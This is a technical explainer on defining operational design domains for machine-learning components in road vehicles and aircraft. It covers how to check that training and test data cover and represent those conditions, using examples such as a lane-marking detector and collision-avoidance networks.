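Every rule has to yield a yes or no for any situation, so that a program can decide whether the situation lies inside the ODD. A program can also compare two ODDs. In ASAM's example, a city expects cyclists, fog, snow and dense traffic, and a vehicle's ODD leaves out all four. The comparison shows that the vehicle is not allowed to drive itself in that city.

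The writers of an ODD must also decide how to treat attributes they do not list. OpenODD offers a permissive mode, which puts unlisted attributes inside the ODD, and a restrictive mode, which puts them outside. ASAM recommends the restrictive mode. Werner and colleagues instead assume that unlisted attributes have no effect on the system, and somebody must later validate that assumption. The restrictive mode seems the better default for a safety component, because forgetting an attribute then makes the system less available rather than less safe.

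Neither convention helps much with a condition that is missing from the taxonomy. ISO 34503 builds on PAS 1883, a taxonomy from the British standards body BSI, and ASAM notes that PAS 1883 itself acknowledges that no list of attributes can be exhaustive. ASAM therefore considers an ODD complete if it addresses every attribute in the taxonomy, which means a complete ODD can still omit a condition that causes an accident.

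### The car's domain and the detector's domain

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses "operational domain" for the operating conditions of a whole system and "operational design domain" (ODD) for those of its AI/ML constituent, which is the trained model together with its pre- and post-processing. The car industry uses "ODD" for the whole driving system, and ASAM uses "operational domain" for real-world conditions, whether or not anyone designed for them. Readers of documents from both industries have to check which meaning applies. "System's domain" and "component's domain" are less ambiguous terms.

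A component needs its own domain, not a copy of the system's. Werner and colleagues show this with PYCASX, a research system that warns pilots of collisions. The system's domain includes altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet. The network that advises pilots to climb or descend doesn't use absolute altitude, so its domain instead contains the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, up to 10,000 feet either way. That limit follows from two other entries in the domain, a maximum climb or descent rate of 5,000 feet per minute for each aircraft and a maximum look-ahead time of 60 seconds. In that time, the two aircraft can close a gap of at most 10,000 feet.

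For a camera component, the conversion adds parameters. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) lists brightness, contrast and blur for optical sensors. Werner and colleagues add the sensor's position, orientation, resolution and signal-to-noise ratio. These parameters matter because the network receives only pixel values, which depend heavily on the camera. Suppose the exposure time rises from 1 to 10 milliseconds at dusk. A car travelling at 31 metres per second then moves 31 centimetres during one exposure instead of 3, which smears a 30-centimetre fragment of road paint across about twice its length and makes it fainter. A car whose camera has a more sensitive chip could keep the short exposure, but its images would be noisier. Listing dusk as an included condition is correct for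 both cars but doesn't capture the difference between the images their networks receive.

The component's table can also expose assumptions. Werner and colleagues set GPS inaccuracy to none and, in line with earlier research, the pilot's reaction time to 0 seconds. Taken literally, that reaction time excludes every human pilot, since none can react instantly. The assumption does little harm in a research prototype, and because it is in the table, an assessor can see it and reject it.

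EASA also wants the component's domain to state how often each value occurs. Werner and colleagues add a column for this distribution and another for the sensor that supplies the value. They fill in the distribution only for constants, because they expect the rest to depend on the data the team collects. This is a weakness, because the column should contain the distribution the component will meet in operation. If a team copies the distribution from its own dataset, the dataset will match the column whenever the two are later compared. The details of the guidance may still change, since EASA (2026) put a third issue out for consultation until August 2026.

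### Data inside, at the edge of and outside the domain

Kaakai and colleagues sort the parameters of a domain into three groups. Environmental parameters, such as temperature and blur, lie outside the product. Operational parameters, such as altitude and pitch angle, describe what the product is doing. System health parameters cover the faults it must tolerate. This last group is easy to forget when specifying a lane-marking detector, which may have to work with a scratched windscreen or a camera that is misaligned by a degree.

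One example is a flight envelope, the set of altitudes and speeds at which an aircraft may fly. A learned component helps only during take-off, so its domain is the part of the envelope from Mach 0 to 0.4 (Mach number is the ratio of airspeed to the local speed of sound) and from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. The developers have too few recordings of take-offs from below sea level, so they restrict the trained model to altitudes of 0 feet and above. The component must recognise take-offs below sea level and pass them to some other function. The model's domain is therefore smaller than the component's, which is smaller than the aircraft's. Developers may also make a model's domain larger than the system's to gain some robustness.

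Any data point then falls into a category, which depends on whose domain one has in mind.

| Category | Meaning | Take-off example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the domain | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft, for the component |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | The same point, for the model |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination that can occur | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft, for the component |
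| Infeasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination that cannot occur | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where there are no runways |
| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft |
| Inlier | Wrong data that look nominal | The same outlier after a scaling error, at 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Inside the domain as written, but outside it if the writers had included a missing parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air |

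The formal definition of a corner case requires "at least one" parameter to be at its limit, which would make every edge case a corner case too. The examples only make sense if two or more parameters are at their limits, as in the table.

Some outliers are evidence that the domain is wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so a component used on one will operate at speeds outside its domain, up to about Mach 0.5. The developers either meant to exclude cargo aircraft or missed a requirement. For this reason, Kaakai and colleagues want teams to analyse outliers found in service.

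Novel data are a worse problem because nothing marks them as novel. In the example, the domain has no entry for air temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number, and the model responds as if the aircraft were flying at Mach 0.225. The numbers are notional, since air would have to be at about 190 °C to lower the Mach number from 0.3 to 0.225, but warmer air does have this effect. Kaakai and colleagues point out that monitoring may not catch such data in operation. If engineers could detect the relevant feature, they would already have made it a parameter. They can sometimes detect its effect, when the output leaves its permitted range. Otherwise, protection depends on finding the right parameters beforehand.

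### Deriving the domain from recorded data

Experts can overlook parameters and struggle to say which values occur together. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) therefore compute the operating domain from recordings in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*. All four are from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and also co-authored the expert-led framework by Werner and colleagues.

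The method treats each recorded condition as a point with one coordinate per parameter, and it works as follows.

1. Engineers separate the records into points inside the domain and, if they have any, points known to lie outside it. They set some inside points aside for calibration and merge duplicates among the rest.
2. The program places a bell-shaped function, or kernel, on each remaining inside point x_i. The kernel's value α_i(x) is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance.
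3. It combines the kernels into one affinity between 0 and 1:

   α(x) = 1 − (1 − α_1(x)) × (1 − α_2(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

4. If a known outside point has too high an affinity, the program shrinks the kernel that contributes most to it, and repeats this until every such point falls below a set limit.
5. It uses the calibration points to choose a threshold ζ. A condition x belongs to the domain if α(x) ≥ ζ.

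For example, if two nearby records each give a condition an affinity of 0.6, the combined affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. The width of the kernels determines how far the domain extends beyond the records. The program sets the maximum width to the typical gap between neighbouring points multiplied by √(ln N), which is about 2.6 for a thousand points. Isolated points get much narrower kernels, so a stray record adds little to the domain.

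Christensen and colleagues first tested the method on artificial domains of known shape, comparing it with the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the points. The score was the area shared by the derived and true domains, divided by the area covered by either. On a domain of two separate discs, the kernels scored 0.855 and the hull 0.488, because the hull included the space between the discs. On a ring, the two scored about the same. On a five-dimensional domain with a fixed threshold of 0.5, the method wrongly accepted 86% of the points outside the domain, and the result depended heavily on the kernel width. The calibrated threshold in step 5 is meant to deal with this.

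A further test used 622,110 records from the vertical part of a collision avoidance system and 385,925 from the horizontal part, for which experts had already defined the domains. More than 99% of the test points that the method accepted belonged to the known domain. But with the threshold set to exclude at most 10% of valid conditions, the method rejected 41% of the valid test points for the vertical part and 54% for the horizontal part.

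These figures are consistent with the 10% limit, because the limit holds for new conditions from the same source as the records, and those records did not cover large parts of the known domain. More records of the same kind would hardly have helped, since samples of 5,000 vertical records matched the known domain almost exactly as well as the full set.

Any gap in the data becomes a gap in the derived domain. If a team never recorded rainy nights, the method will exclude them. That may be acceptable if the car can recognise a rainy night and switch the function off. Using the derived domain to judge whether the data are complete is a serious mistake, because they will look complete however little the team collected. The method will also include conditions that are unsafe for the car if drivers regularly used it in them, because those conditions are in the recordings. Christensen and colleagues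 acknowledge both limits and offer the result as one piece of evidence alongside expert judgement.

Under the stricter process that Werner and colleagues propose, experts define the domain from a description of the intended use, refine it with the relevant standards, and review it. The experts may search existing datasets for attributes they missed but should not generate the domain from them. Werner and colleagues found it unclear whether EASA would accept a domain derived from data. In their own case, experts added attributes missing from an earlier six-attribute ODD for the same kind of collision avoidance, including the type of aircraft. Without that attribute, the earlier ODD's data could include helicopters without breaking any rule. There is less support for searching datasets, since the one they examined yielded no new attribute.

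The stricter position seems right for the definition itself, because an ODD states what people intend, which recordings of past operation can't show. The kernel method is more useful as a check on the experts. If recorded conditions fall outside the experts' domain, the experts may have missed something, as with the cargo aircraft. If part of the experts' domain contains no records, the team must collect some or remove that part from the domain.

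A team can give up part of the domain more easily if it has divided the domain into parts. The context field in the York requirements template already ties each requirement to one part. Koopman, Osyk and Weast, whose work Kaakai and colleagues cite, divide an ODD into "micro-ODDs", each with its own limits on safety-relevant parameters. Teams can tie validation tests to each micro-ODD. A team could release the lane-marking detector for dry roads while it still gathers evidence for wet ones. It would then have to show that the car detects when it passes from one part into another.

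### Do human categories matter to a network?

All these methods describe conditions with quantities and categories that people chose. In the 2024 position paper *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid object that a network works on arrays of numbers, and that the differences that matter in those arrays need not match the ones people notice. Fog is hard for human drivers, but it may or may not be hard for a particular network, which may fail on something no person would find difficult. In their illustration, an object detector labels street art on a building as a bus. They argue that refining the human description and adding data will "plug a few more holes" at best, and may create false confidence.

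They propose investigating the trained model to find where it actually works. Engineers would translate the result back into real-world terms, look for dangerous gaps, and deal with them elsewhere in the system where possible. They would retrain only if a gap were severe and they had no better remedy, because retraining may again change where the model works.

The objection is a good one, but some of its examples support it better than others. Ryan and McDermid also cite the fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, where an automated car kept changing its classification of a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle. "A person pushing a bicycle" is an ordinary human category, and a more careful list of road users would have included it. The objection is stronger for differences that have no everyday name, such as a pattern of sensor noise. Measured image parameters like blur and contrast partly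 address it because they bring the description closer to what the network receives, but someone still has to think of them in advance.

A domain found inside the model could not replace the one that people write, because it would describe where this model works, and the developers need to state where the car must work. A driver or a road authority also needs a boundary in terms they can recognise. Suppose the detector fails whenever the image contrast near the horizon drops below a certain value. The developers would have to find out which roads and weather cause this before they could tell anyone when not to rely on it. Ryan and McDermid count this translation into recognisable terms among the substantial challenges. They report no experiment and say they are unsure how feasible their approach is.

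Teams can already do a limited version of this. If test errors vary widely among images with the same attribute values, those values are too coarse to describe how difficult an image is, and the team should look for what distinguishes the images with large errors from those with small ones.

### An ODD for the lane-marking detector

The following example ODD for the lane-marking detector is small enough to enumerate. Its limits are plausible but do not come from a standard.

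| Attribute | Included values | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Dry; light rain (up to 5 mm per hour); heavy rain (5 to 20 mm per hour); fog (visibility 200 to 1,000 m) | Snow, hail, heavier rain, thicker fog |
| Light | Daylight; dawn or dusk; night with street lighting; night without it | None |
| Road surface | Dry; wet; standing water | Ice, snow, gravel |
| Marking condition | Intact; worn; partly missing | No markings |
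| Curvature | Straight (radius above 3,000 m); gentle (1,000 to 3,000 m); tight (500 to 1,000 m) | Radius below 500 m |
| Traffic | No vehicle hides a line; vehicles hide part of a line; vehicles hide most of a line | Both lines fully hidden |

The values give 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 combinations. Some of them cannot occur, because a road does not stay dry while rain is falling on it:

weather = light rain or heavy rain ⇒ road surface ≠ dry

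This rule removes 2 × 4 × 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 216 combinations and leaves 1,080. The team also needs a rule for mixed cases, such as fog with light rain, because the table allows only one weather value per image. The annotators might record whichever condition reduces visibility more. Exposure time, blur and sensor noise are not in the table, but the camera's software can store them as numbers with each image. The component's domain should give a range for each.

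### The attribute that nobody listed

In Germany, road crews lay yellow temporary lines at roadworks, and these override the permanent white lines, which often remain visible beside them. The example ODD has no attribute for temporary lines. An image of roadworks on a sunny day may therefore have the values dry weather, daylight, dry surface, intact markings, straight road and no hidden lines. The image is a novelty in the sense of Kaakai and colleagues, even though this combination of values looks like the easiest.

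Suppose the detector always follows the white lines. When the team counts its data, this combination is probably the fullest of the 1,080, so the count gives no reason to collect more. Suppose also that the test set has 1,000 images for the combination and the detector fails only on the ten from roadworks. It scores 99%, and the ten failures would not stand out in a report that breaks the results down by attribute. If the labelling rules do not mention temporary lines either, some annotators may have marked the white ones, and the test counts those failures as successes. On the road, the car passes a check of the six attributes and so counts as inside its domain. At 80 km/h it takes more than 22 seconds to pass through 500 metres of roadworks, but the York requirements allow a dangerous position error to last no more than 1.43 seconds.

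OpenODD's restrictive mode would formally exclude temporary markings from the domain, but no check would enforce this, because no image or sensor reading has a value for the attribute. The team has to learn of the attribute from a source outside its own list, such as a road authority's manual, a crash report, an annotator who asks which line to mark, or a close look at the ten failures. Adding it later with two values, "permanent only" and "temporary present", doubles the 1,080 combinations to 2,160, and the annotators have to go through every image again because nobody recorded it the first time.

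## Checking that the data cover and represent those conditions

Once a team has listed its operating conditions, it can count how many of its images show each one. The lane-marking detector's images may include no unlit roads in heavy rain, in which case nobody knows how it performs there. Or they may include so many that its average performance across all the images is a poor measure of how it performs in ordinary driving.

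### Two properties that pull apart

EASA (2024) defines a dataset as complete if it sufficiently covers the whole ODD, and as representative if its key characteristics are distributed similarly to those of the inputs in actual use. These definitions are from its slides on MLEAP, a two-year research project on approving machine learning in aviation.

Recording ordinary driving at random produces representative data but few rare conditions. Suppose a combination of conditions occurs in one image in 100,000. The probability that a random set of 100,000 images contains none is:

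(1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37

If 200 of the 1,080 possible combinations in the example ODD were this rare, the set would miss about 74 of them. With 300,000 images, the probability of missing any given one falls to 5%, but the team would still have only about three images of each rare combination. To average 100 images of each, the team would need ten million images in total.

Collecting the same number of images for every combination fills the gaps but distorts the frequencies. Suppose, for simplicity, that wet nights make up a tenth of all driving and dry days the rest, and that the detector errs in 11% of wet-night images and 1% of dry-day images. The error rate on the road is 2%, but a test set with equal numbers of both gives 6%. Training on balanced data can similarly skew the network's outputs, which may reflect a much higher rate of worn or missing paint than occurs on the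 road.

Teams usually keep two test sets, one sampled naturally and one balanced, or reweight a balanced set. Each image's weight is its condition's share of driving divided by that condition's share of the dataset. Here the dry days get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and the wet nights 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which brings the estimate back to 2%. Reweighting cannot help with a condition that has no images, and if a common condition has only a few, the estimate depends heavily on them. Reweighting also requires the shares of driving, which a balanced dataset can't supply. The team therefore still needs some naturally sampled driving, but to estimate the shares it only has to record the conditions, not label the lines.

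Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues say in *MLEAP Final Report* that the trade-off is necessary because developers must amplify rare cases before a model can learn them. They also identify a more basic difficulty, which is that measuring either property objectively requires knowing the exact extent and distribution of whatever the data should show.

### Building a dataset from an ODD

Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) work through the process for a runway detector in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* They start from the system's domain, a cone of positions and orientations from which an aircraft may land. Six parameters define it, including a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll angle of up to 10 degrees in either direction.

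The network receives images, so the next step is to work out how the runway looks to a camera from within the cone. Standard projection formulas convert each position and orientation into pixel coordinates for the runway's corners, so the ranges for distance and angle become ranges for the runway's place, size and shape in the image. The same step is useful for lane markings. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a line 15 centimetres wide is 15 pixels wide at 10 metres and 1.5 pixels wide at 100 metres. If the network must find lines 100 metres ahead, the data must therefore include images of lines that narrow.

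Experts then sort the visible features into three groups by their relevance to the task. A runway must have its four-sided shape and main markings. Tyre marks or a control tower may support a detection, but the detector has to work without them. The colour of the surrounding fields should not affect the result. The dataset should vary the features in the last two groups so that the network is less likely to rely on them.

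Finally, the team writes data quality requirements for the suitability of the source, completeness, representativeness and the accuracy of the labels. Cappi and colleagues changed the ODD because of the source requirement. Labelling enough real images was too expensive, so they generated most of their images with Google Earth Studio, which could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes. They restricted the ODD to clear daylight, and lifted the restriction after they added Microsoft Flight Simulator as a source.

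The resulting dataset, LARD, spans the whole cone and includes airports around the world. But the checks showed that it has few images in which the runway looks large, so the detector may be poorly trained for the last moments before landing. They also showed that the runway in the real footage tends to sit towards the bottom right, apparently because of where the cameras were mounted in the cockpits.

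The check of representativeness is less convincing. Cappi and colleagues assume that the test set represents the ODD and compare the training set with it. Agreement shows only that the two sets are alike, which is unsurprising when one generator produced most of both. Their definition of representativeness also differs from MLEAP's in that it requires the data to match the *specified* distribution. Engineers can check this more easily than a match with real operation, but a match shows that the data represent real operation only as far as the specification does.

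### Tracing images to conditions and back

According to Cappi and colleagues, under the aviation standard ARP6983, which was still in preparation when they wrote, teams are expected to trace in both directions between the operational design domain (ODD) and the dataset. Tracing from the ODD to the data shows which conditions have no images, and tracing back shows which images belong to no listed condition. The team can then remove those images or ask whether the ODD is wrong.

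*Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* (Rabe) proposes a formal way to check coverage. It defines a scenario as a combination of the vehicle's own possible motion, that of other road users or aircraft, and an environment. Logical rules exclude implausible scenarios, such as a car crossing a motorway. A "support function" then maps each scenario to the data points that show it. A program can use this mapping to check whether every scenario has some data, whether each has enough, and whether the distribution is unbiased. It can also discard data the ODD does not need. According to the abstract, this shrinks datasets substantially while preserving performance, but the paper is a doctoral plan, and the experiments needed to show this are among its next steps.

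For the lane-marking detector, each image needs a value for each of the six attributes and a record of where each value came from. The light level might come from the clock and a map of street lamps, and the marking condition from an annotator. The record should also include the camera settings, the drive, the exact place, the version of the labelling rules, and whether the image is real. The team can then look up every image of a wet, unlit, tight bend. An image with snow on the road matches no allowed value, so it is excluded.

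### Pairs, triples and projections

The six attributes of the example ODD give 1,296 full combinations but only 166 pairs of values. For example, weather and light form 4 × 4 = 16 pairs, and weather and road surface form 4 × 3 = 12. Each image shows one pair of values for each of the 15 pairs of attributes, so a few dozen well-chosen images can cover all 166.

The idea of covering every pair of conditions comes from software testing, where many faults occur when just two settings combine. But some detector failures occur only when three conditions combine. Suppose a dataset has images of heavy rain at night on intact lines, heavy rain by day on worn lines, and worn lines on a dry night. It covers every pair among heavy rain, night and worn lines, but has no image with all three.

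| Coverage required | Cells, before and after removing rain on a dry road | What full coverage can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | 20 and 20 | Heavy rain at night |
| Pairs | 166 and 164 | Heavy rain at night on worn lines |
| Triples | 732 and 706 | The same on a tight bend |
| All six attributes | 1,296 and 1,080 | Whatever depends on an unlisted attribute, such as temporary lines |

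Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, generalise these counts and add a required number of images. Their measure looks at every group of *k* attributes and ignores the others, which amounts to projecting the data onto those *k* dimensions. Each combination of values within a group is a cell, and the coverage is:

k-projection coverage = Σ min(images in the cell, images required) / Σ images required

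Both sums run over all cells that the rules allow. Because of the minimum, a surplus of sunny images cannot make up for missing rainy ones. Experts give each value a weight, and the number of images required for a cell is normally the product of its values' weights. If heavy rain has a weight of 5 and an unlit night a weight of 4, the team needs 20 images with both.

The saving grows with the number of attributes. Twenty attributes with three values each have about 3.5 billion full combinations, but 1,710 pairs and 30,780 triples. (The paper prints 10,260 for the triples, apparently having multiplied the 1,140 groups of three by 9 instead of 27.)

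Choosing the best image to add next is computationally hard for triples, even without rules about which values can occur together. Cheng and colleagues use an optimisation program with yes-or-no variables. Each value of each attribute has a variable, and exactly one per attribute must be "yes". Each cell that still lacks images also has a variable, which can be "yes" only if the new image has all of that cell's values. The program maximises the number of these cells the image fills, and a driving simulator then draws the scene.

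Their demonstration used six attributes, including weather, curvature and the number of lanes, for a detector of cars ahead. The program started with five images and added six more to reach full pair coverage. The listed values allow 69 pairs and 72 full combinations, so the 11 images did not cover at least 61 of the full combinations.

Coverage can also be high when the labels leave out an important condition. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) measured pair coverage for a network that marks railway tracks in images. The data covered 712 of 714 pairs of labels, or 99.7%. The weather labels included sun, cloud and rain but not fog, so the lack of fog did not lower the coverage score. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog to the test images, the score for overlap between the predicted and true regions fell from 57.7% to 43.9%, though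 real fog may affect a network differently. They also point out that a single image is enough to cover a critical pair unless a team sets a minimum.

### Cutting continuous conditions into cells

Altitude and speed have no natural list of values. EASA suggests dividing such a space into hypercubes, which are boxes with one side per parameter, and checking the data in each. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, turn this suggestion into a procedure:

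1. Combine parameters that describe similar conditions, such as the type and the intensity of precipitation.
2. Find out which parameters depend on one another, and separate dependencies that follow from physics from those that are only statistical.
3. Write rules that remove combinations which cannot occur or cannot affect safety.
4. Divide each remaining parameter into bins, with finer bins where small differences matter more.
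5. Calculate the share of the remaining cells that contain at least one data point. List the empty cells, create scenarios for them, and repeat until the share is 100%.

A statistical dependency can show that a combination is unlikely, but under a strict reading of completeness the team must cover it anyway. The team can remove unlikely combinations in step 3 only if the certification authority agrees.

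The case study is VerticalCAS, a research system in which neural networks tell a pilot to climb or descend. Its five inputs are the altitude difference to the other aircraft (100 bins), the two aircraft's vertical speeds (32 bins each), the time to their closest approach (60 bins) and the previous advice (9 values). These combine into 55,296,000 cells. Stefani and colleagues reduce the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advice to one bin each, which leaves 192,000 cells.

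Two rules shrink this number further. One removes altitude differences that the aircraft cannot close in time:

largest relevant difference = min(1,500 ft, 100 ft + 3,200 ft/min × time to closest approach)

Ten seconds before the closest approach, for example, the limit is 633 feet. The other rule removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. Together, the two rules cut the number of cells by 60%, to 76,416.

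The team then checked 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations. The rows occupied only 6,455 of the 192,000 cells (3.4%) and 2,001 of the 76,416 (2.6%), which shows that a dataset's size is a poor measure of its completeness. The low coverage is unsurprising because the simulations had a different purpose. The list of empty cells is probably the most useful result.

Stefani and colleagues' claim that the reduction discards no safety-relevant combination is doubtful. The rule on altitude is cautious because it allows for the fastest possible climb or descent, but the rule on aircraft that are moving apart does not allow for a change of direction. An aircraft that is below another and descending is safe while it keeps descending, but the network would create a danger if it wrongly told the pilot to climb. An assessor would want data on those situations, and about 69% of the cells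 that the simulations had reached lie in the removed part. The earlier step from 55 million cells to 192,000 also left out every encounter in which the other aircraft climbs or descends. That suits the recorded scenarios, in which the other aircraft always flew level, but not a system for real traffic.

The paper lists other limits. A covered cell shows that somebody tried the condition, but not whether the network gave the right answer. Inputs that are close together in the ODD may also have very different representations inside the network. The bins had a constant width, although step 4 calls for finer bins where safety requires them, and the case was too small to need step 1. The method does not handle categories without a natural order, so a team could use it for rainfall in millimetres but not for the type of road surface.

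The procedure addresses two of EASA's objectives. DM-08 is for applicants to verify that the test data cover the whole ODD with the necessary completeness and representativeness. LM-16, as the same group describes it elsewhere, provides for coverage of pairs of ODD parameters. Requiring every full combination is much stricter. The three inputs that kept more than one bin have 11,120 pairs of bins, compared with 192,000 full combinations before the rules apply.

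Geometric measures avoid bins but have other problems. A convex hull around the data does not change when new data fall inside it, so it cannot show that a gap there has closed. Another measure adds up the volumes of spheres around the data points, and can exceed 100% if the spheres overlap.

### Comparing the proportions

Even if every cell is full, the proportions may be wrong. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this second property, representativeness, for VerticalCAS and its horizontal counterpart.

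For each parameter, the team first decides what distribution the data should have. It bases this on real-world data if it has any. Otherwise it turns to data from representative simulations, then to a physically plausible assumption such as a uniform distribution, and finally to expert judgement or existing standards. If none of these is available, it flags the parameter as undefined. It records the reason for each choice.

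The obvious way to compare data with a target is the chi-squared test, which EASA's guidance names. It divides the range into bins and adds up the differences between the observed counts O and the expected counts E:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

With 1.97 million rows, the test rejected even the time to closest approach, although its distribution was almost perfectly uniform, as intended. χ² grows with the number of rows, so in a large dataset a negligible deviation becomes statistically significant. Each simulated encounter also produced many successive rows, so the rows were not independent, which makes the test even more likely to reject good data.

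Stefani and colleagues therefore use two measures of how large the deviation is. Cramér's V removes the effect of the number of rows *n*:

V = √(χ² / n)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the target share P of each bin with the observed share Q:

D = Σ P × ln(P / Q)

It is especially sensitive to bins that should contain data but have almost none. Both measures are zero for a perfect match. The paper rates D below 0.05 and V below 0.10 as excellent, and D of 0.50 or more and V of 0.40 or more as failures. These limits are the paper's own guidance, since EASA sets none. A parameter passes only if every bin contains data and both measures are within tolerance.

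| Parameter | Target | Bins with data | KL divergence | Reported V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical: altitude difference | Normal | 89.65% | 1.0382 | 0.1682 |
| Vertical: own vertical speed | Normal | 64.35% | 1.5507 | 0.2357 |
| Vertical: time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.0013 |
| Horizontal: distance | Uniform | 100% | 0.0236 | 0.0212 |
| Horizontal: bearing | Uniform | 99.41% | 1.1164 | 0.2782 |
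| Horizontal: relative heading | Uniform | 95.29% | 1.1599 | 0.5563 |
| Horizontal: other aircraft's speed | Uniform | 100% | 0.0444 | 0.0202 |
| Horizontal: time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0019 | 0.0060 |

The altitude difference between the two aircraft illustrates the problem best. The data reach nearly 90% of the bins but cluster at differences under 500 feet, whereas the target distribution extends 2,800 feet above and below. According to the paper, the target may be wrong, because real encounters also concentrate at small differences. We therefore can't tell from a poor match whether the data or the target should change.

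The V column seems to contain an error. When deviations are small, D should be close to V²/2. For the distance, V²/2 is about 0.0002, but the reported D is a hundred times larger. The mismatch disappears if the program also divided V by √99 (about 10), its maximum for 100 equal bins. In that case, the formula as printed would give the altitude difference a V of about 1.7, which clearly fails, although the paper rates it "good". The bin counts are also unclear, since 100 bins cannot produce a share of 89.65%. The four poorly matched parameters would still fail, because they all have empty bins. But a team that copied the calculation along with the limits could accept data that are far from their target.

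Checking one parameter at a time can also overlook missing combinations. If 20% of the lane-marking images show rain and 30% were taken at night, both shares may match the target exactly even though no image shows a rainy night. The authors leave combinations to the completeness check, which comes second in their process. They reason that data added to correct the proportions would invalidate any earlier check of the combinations. But adding data for missing combinations also changes the proportions, so it can invalidate the earlier check of the proportions.

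This matters more when each cell needs more data points. Adding one row for each of the 74,415 empty cells in the completeness study would increase the 1.97 million rows by less than 4%. At 100 rows per cell, there would be almost four times as many added rows as original ones, and separate datasets would make more sense. The results of the two studies cannot simply be combined, because they set different limits for the same system. The completeness study uses altitude differences up to 1,500 feet and times up to 60 seconds, while the representativeness study uses limits of 2,800 feet and 40 seconds.

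The second study addresses three of EASA's data objectives. Documenting the choice of target distributions supports DA-04, which requires applicants to state their data quality requirements and trace the origin of the data. The two measures support the part of DM-07 on sampling from the prescribed distribution, and the whole loop supports DM-08.

### What happened when MLEAP tried the available methods

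The MLEAP consortium (Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis) found more than 80 methods for assessing data and selected about 20 for testing. Few of the methods existed as ready-made tools. The aviation cases were speech recognition for air traffic control, detection of dents and lightning damage on aircraft, and collision avoidance for drones.

One of the more direct methods searches for "maximum uncovered patterns", the most general combinations of values with too few examples. If the lane-marking data had no images of heavy rain at night, the method would report that combination once instead of listing it separately for every road surface and bend. EASA describes the method as inherently useful for completeness but best suited to a small number of categories. The result also depends on how many examples count as enough.

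Other methods examine the data without a list of conditions. The consortium augmented its damage images by adding altered copies of existing ones. Before and after doing so, it plotted the images in a few dimensions and measured their entropy, roughly the amount of variation within an image. The plot became denser but covered a smaller area, which the team interpreted as greater completeness but lower representativeness. Augmentation also left the pattern of activity inside the network unchanged, and the team concluded that the model had learned nothing from it. These interpretations rely on intuition. A dense plot may contain many copies of one dent, and the drone system's dataset, which was complete by construction, still looked heavily unbalanced.

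Embedding-based measures compare data using embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes for its inputs. Inputs that the network treats as similar usually receive similar lists. Engineers can look for regions of the embedding space that contain operational images but no training images. This could reveal a condition that nobody listed, such as yellow temporary lines at roadworks, but only if the embedding distinguishes yellow lines from white ones. MLEAP tried four kinds of speech embedding to check whether recordings covered the range of possible messages, and none captured meaning.

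The consortium also ran Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding suspicious data, on the damage images. It flagged 284 of 3,659 training images of dents as blurry and 143 as near-duplicates. It found almost nothing wrong with the lightning damage images, though there were only 28 for training, 6 for validation and 3 for testing. Three images are far too few to test anything, but these checks don't detect the shortage if the images are sharp and distinct.

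Galibert and colleagues conclude that no method they tested isolates completeness or representativeness from the many factors that influence them, and that every method needs expert interpretation. They recommend using the ODD to decide what data to collect and the trained model's errors to find what is still missing. According to EASA, the project's early findings went into the second issue of the agency's guidance, and the final report will support its rulemaking on AI.

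### Synthetic images and pretrained networks

A simulator can fill an empty cell in minutes when real images are rare, but synthetic images raise the coverage count whether or not they are realistic. A simulated wet night might have correct rain and darkness but leave out the spray behind lorries, which may be what hides the lines.

Cappi and colleagues require a comparison of synthetic images with real ones but leave it to future work. In their dataset, nothing ever hides a corner of the runway in the synthetic images, but something may in real cockpit footage. The synthetic images also come with the distance to the runway, while the real ones come only with the time to landing, so comparing them involves assuming that aircraft land at similar speeds.

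A team can measure part of the gap between simulated and real images by recreating real scenes in the simulator and comparing the detector's errors on each pair of images. If the errors differ on dry days, the team has little reason to trust the simulator for wet nights. Even if they agree, relying on the simulator for wet nights is an extrapolation, because the team has no real images of those conditions to compare. The team should therefore report real and synthetic coverage separately, and treat a cell with only synthetic images as untested on real roads.

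Developers often start from a pretrained network, which somebody else trained on a large general collection, and adjust it with their own images. Checking only their own images therefore leaves out much of the data the network learned from. Part of Sahu and Carlan's railway model came from a network trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs that anyone can examine. If a supplier does not disclose its training data, the team cannot know which conditions those data covered or what unwanted patterns the network learned from them. The team also can't rule out that the network was trained on the test images, which is a real possibility if they come from a public driving dataset.

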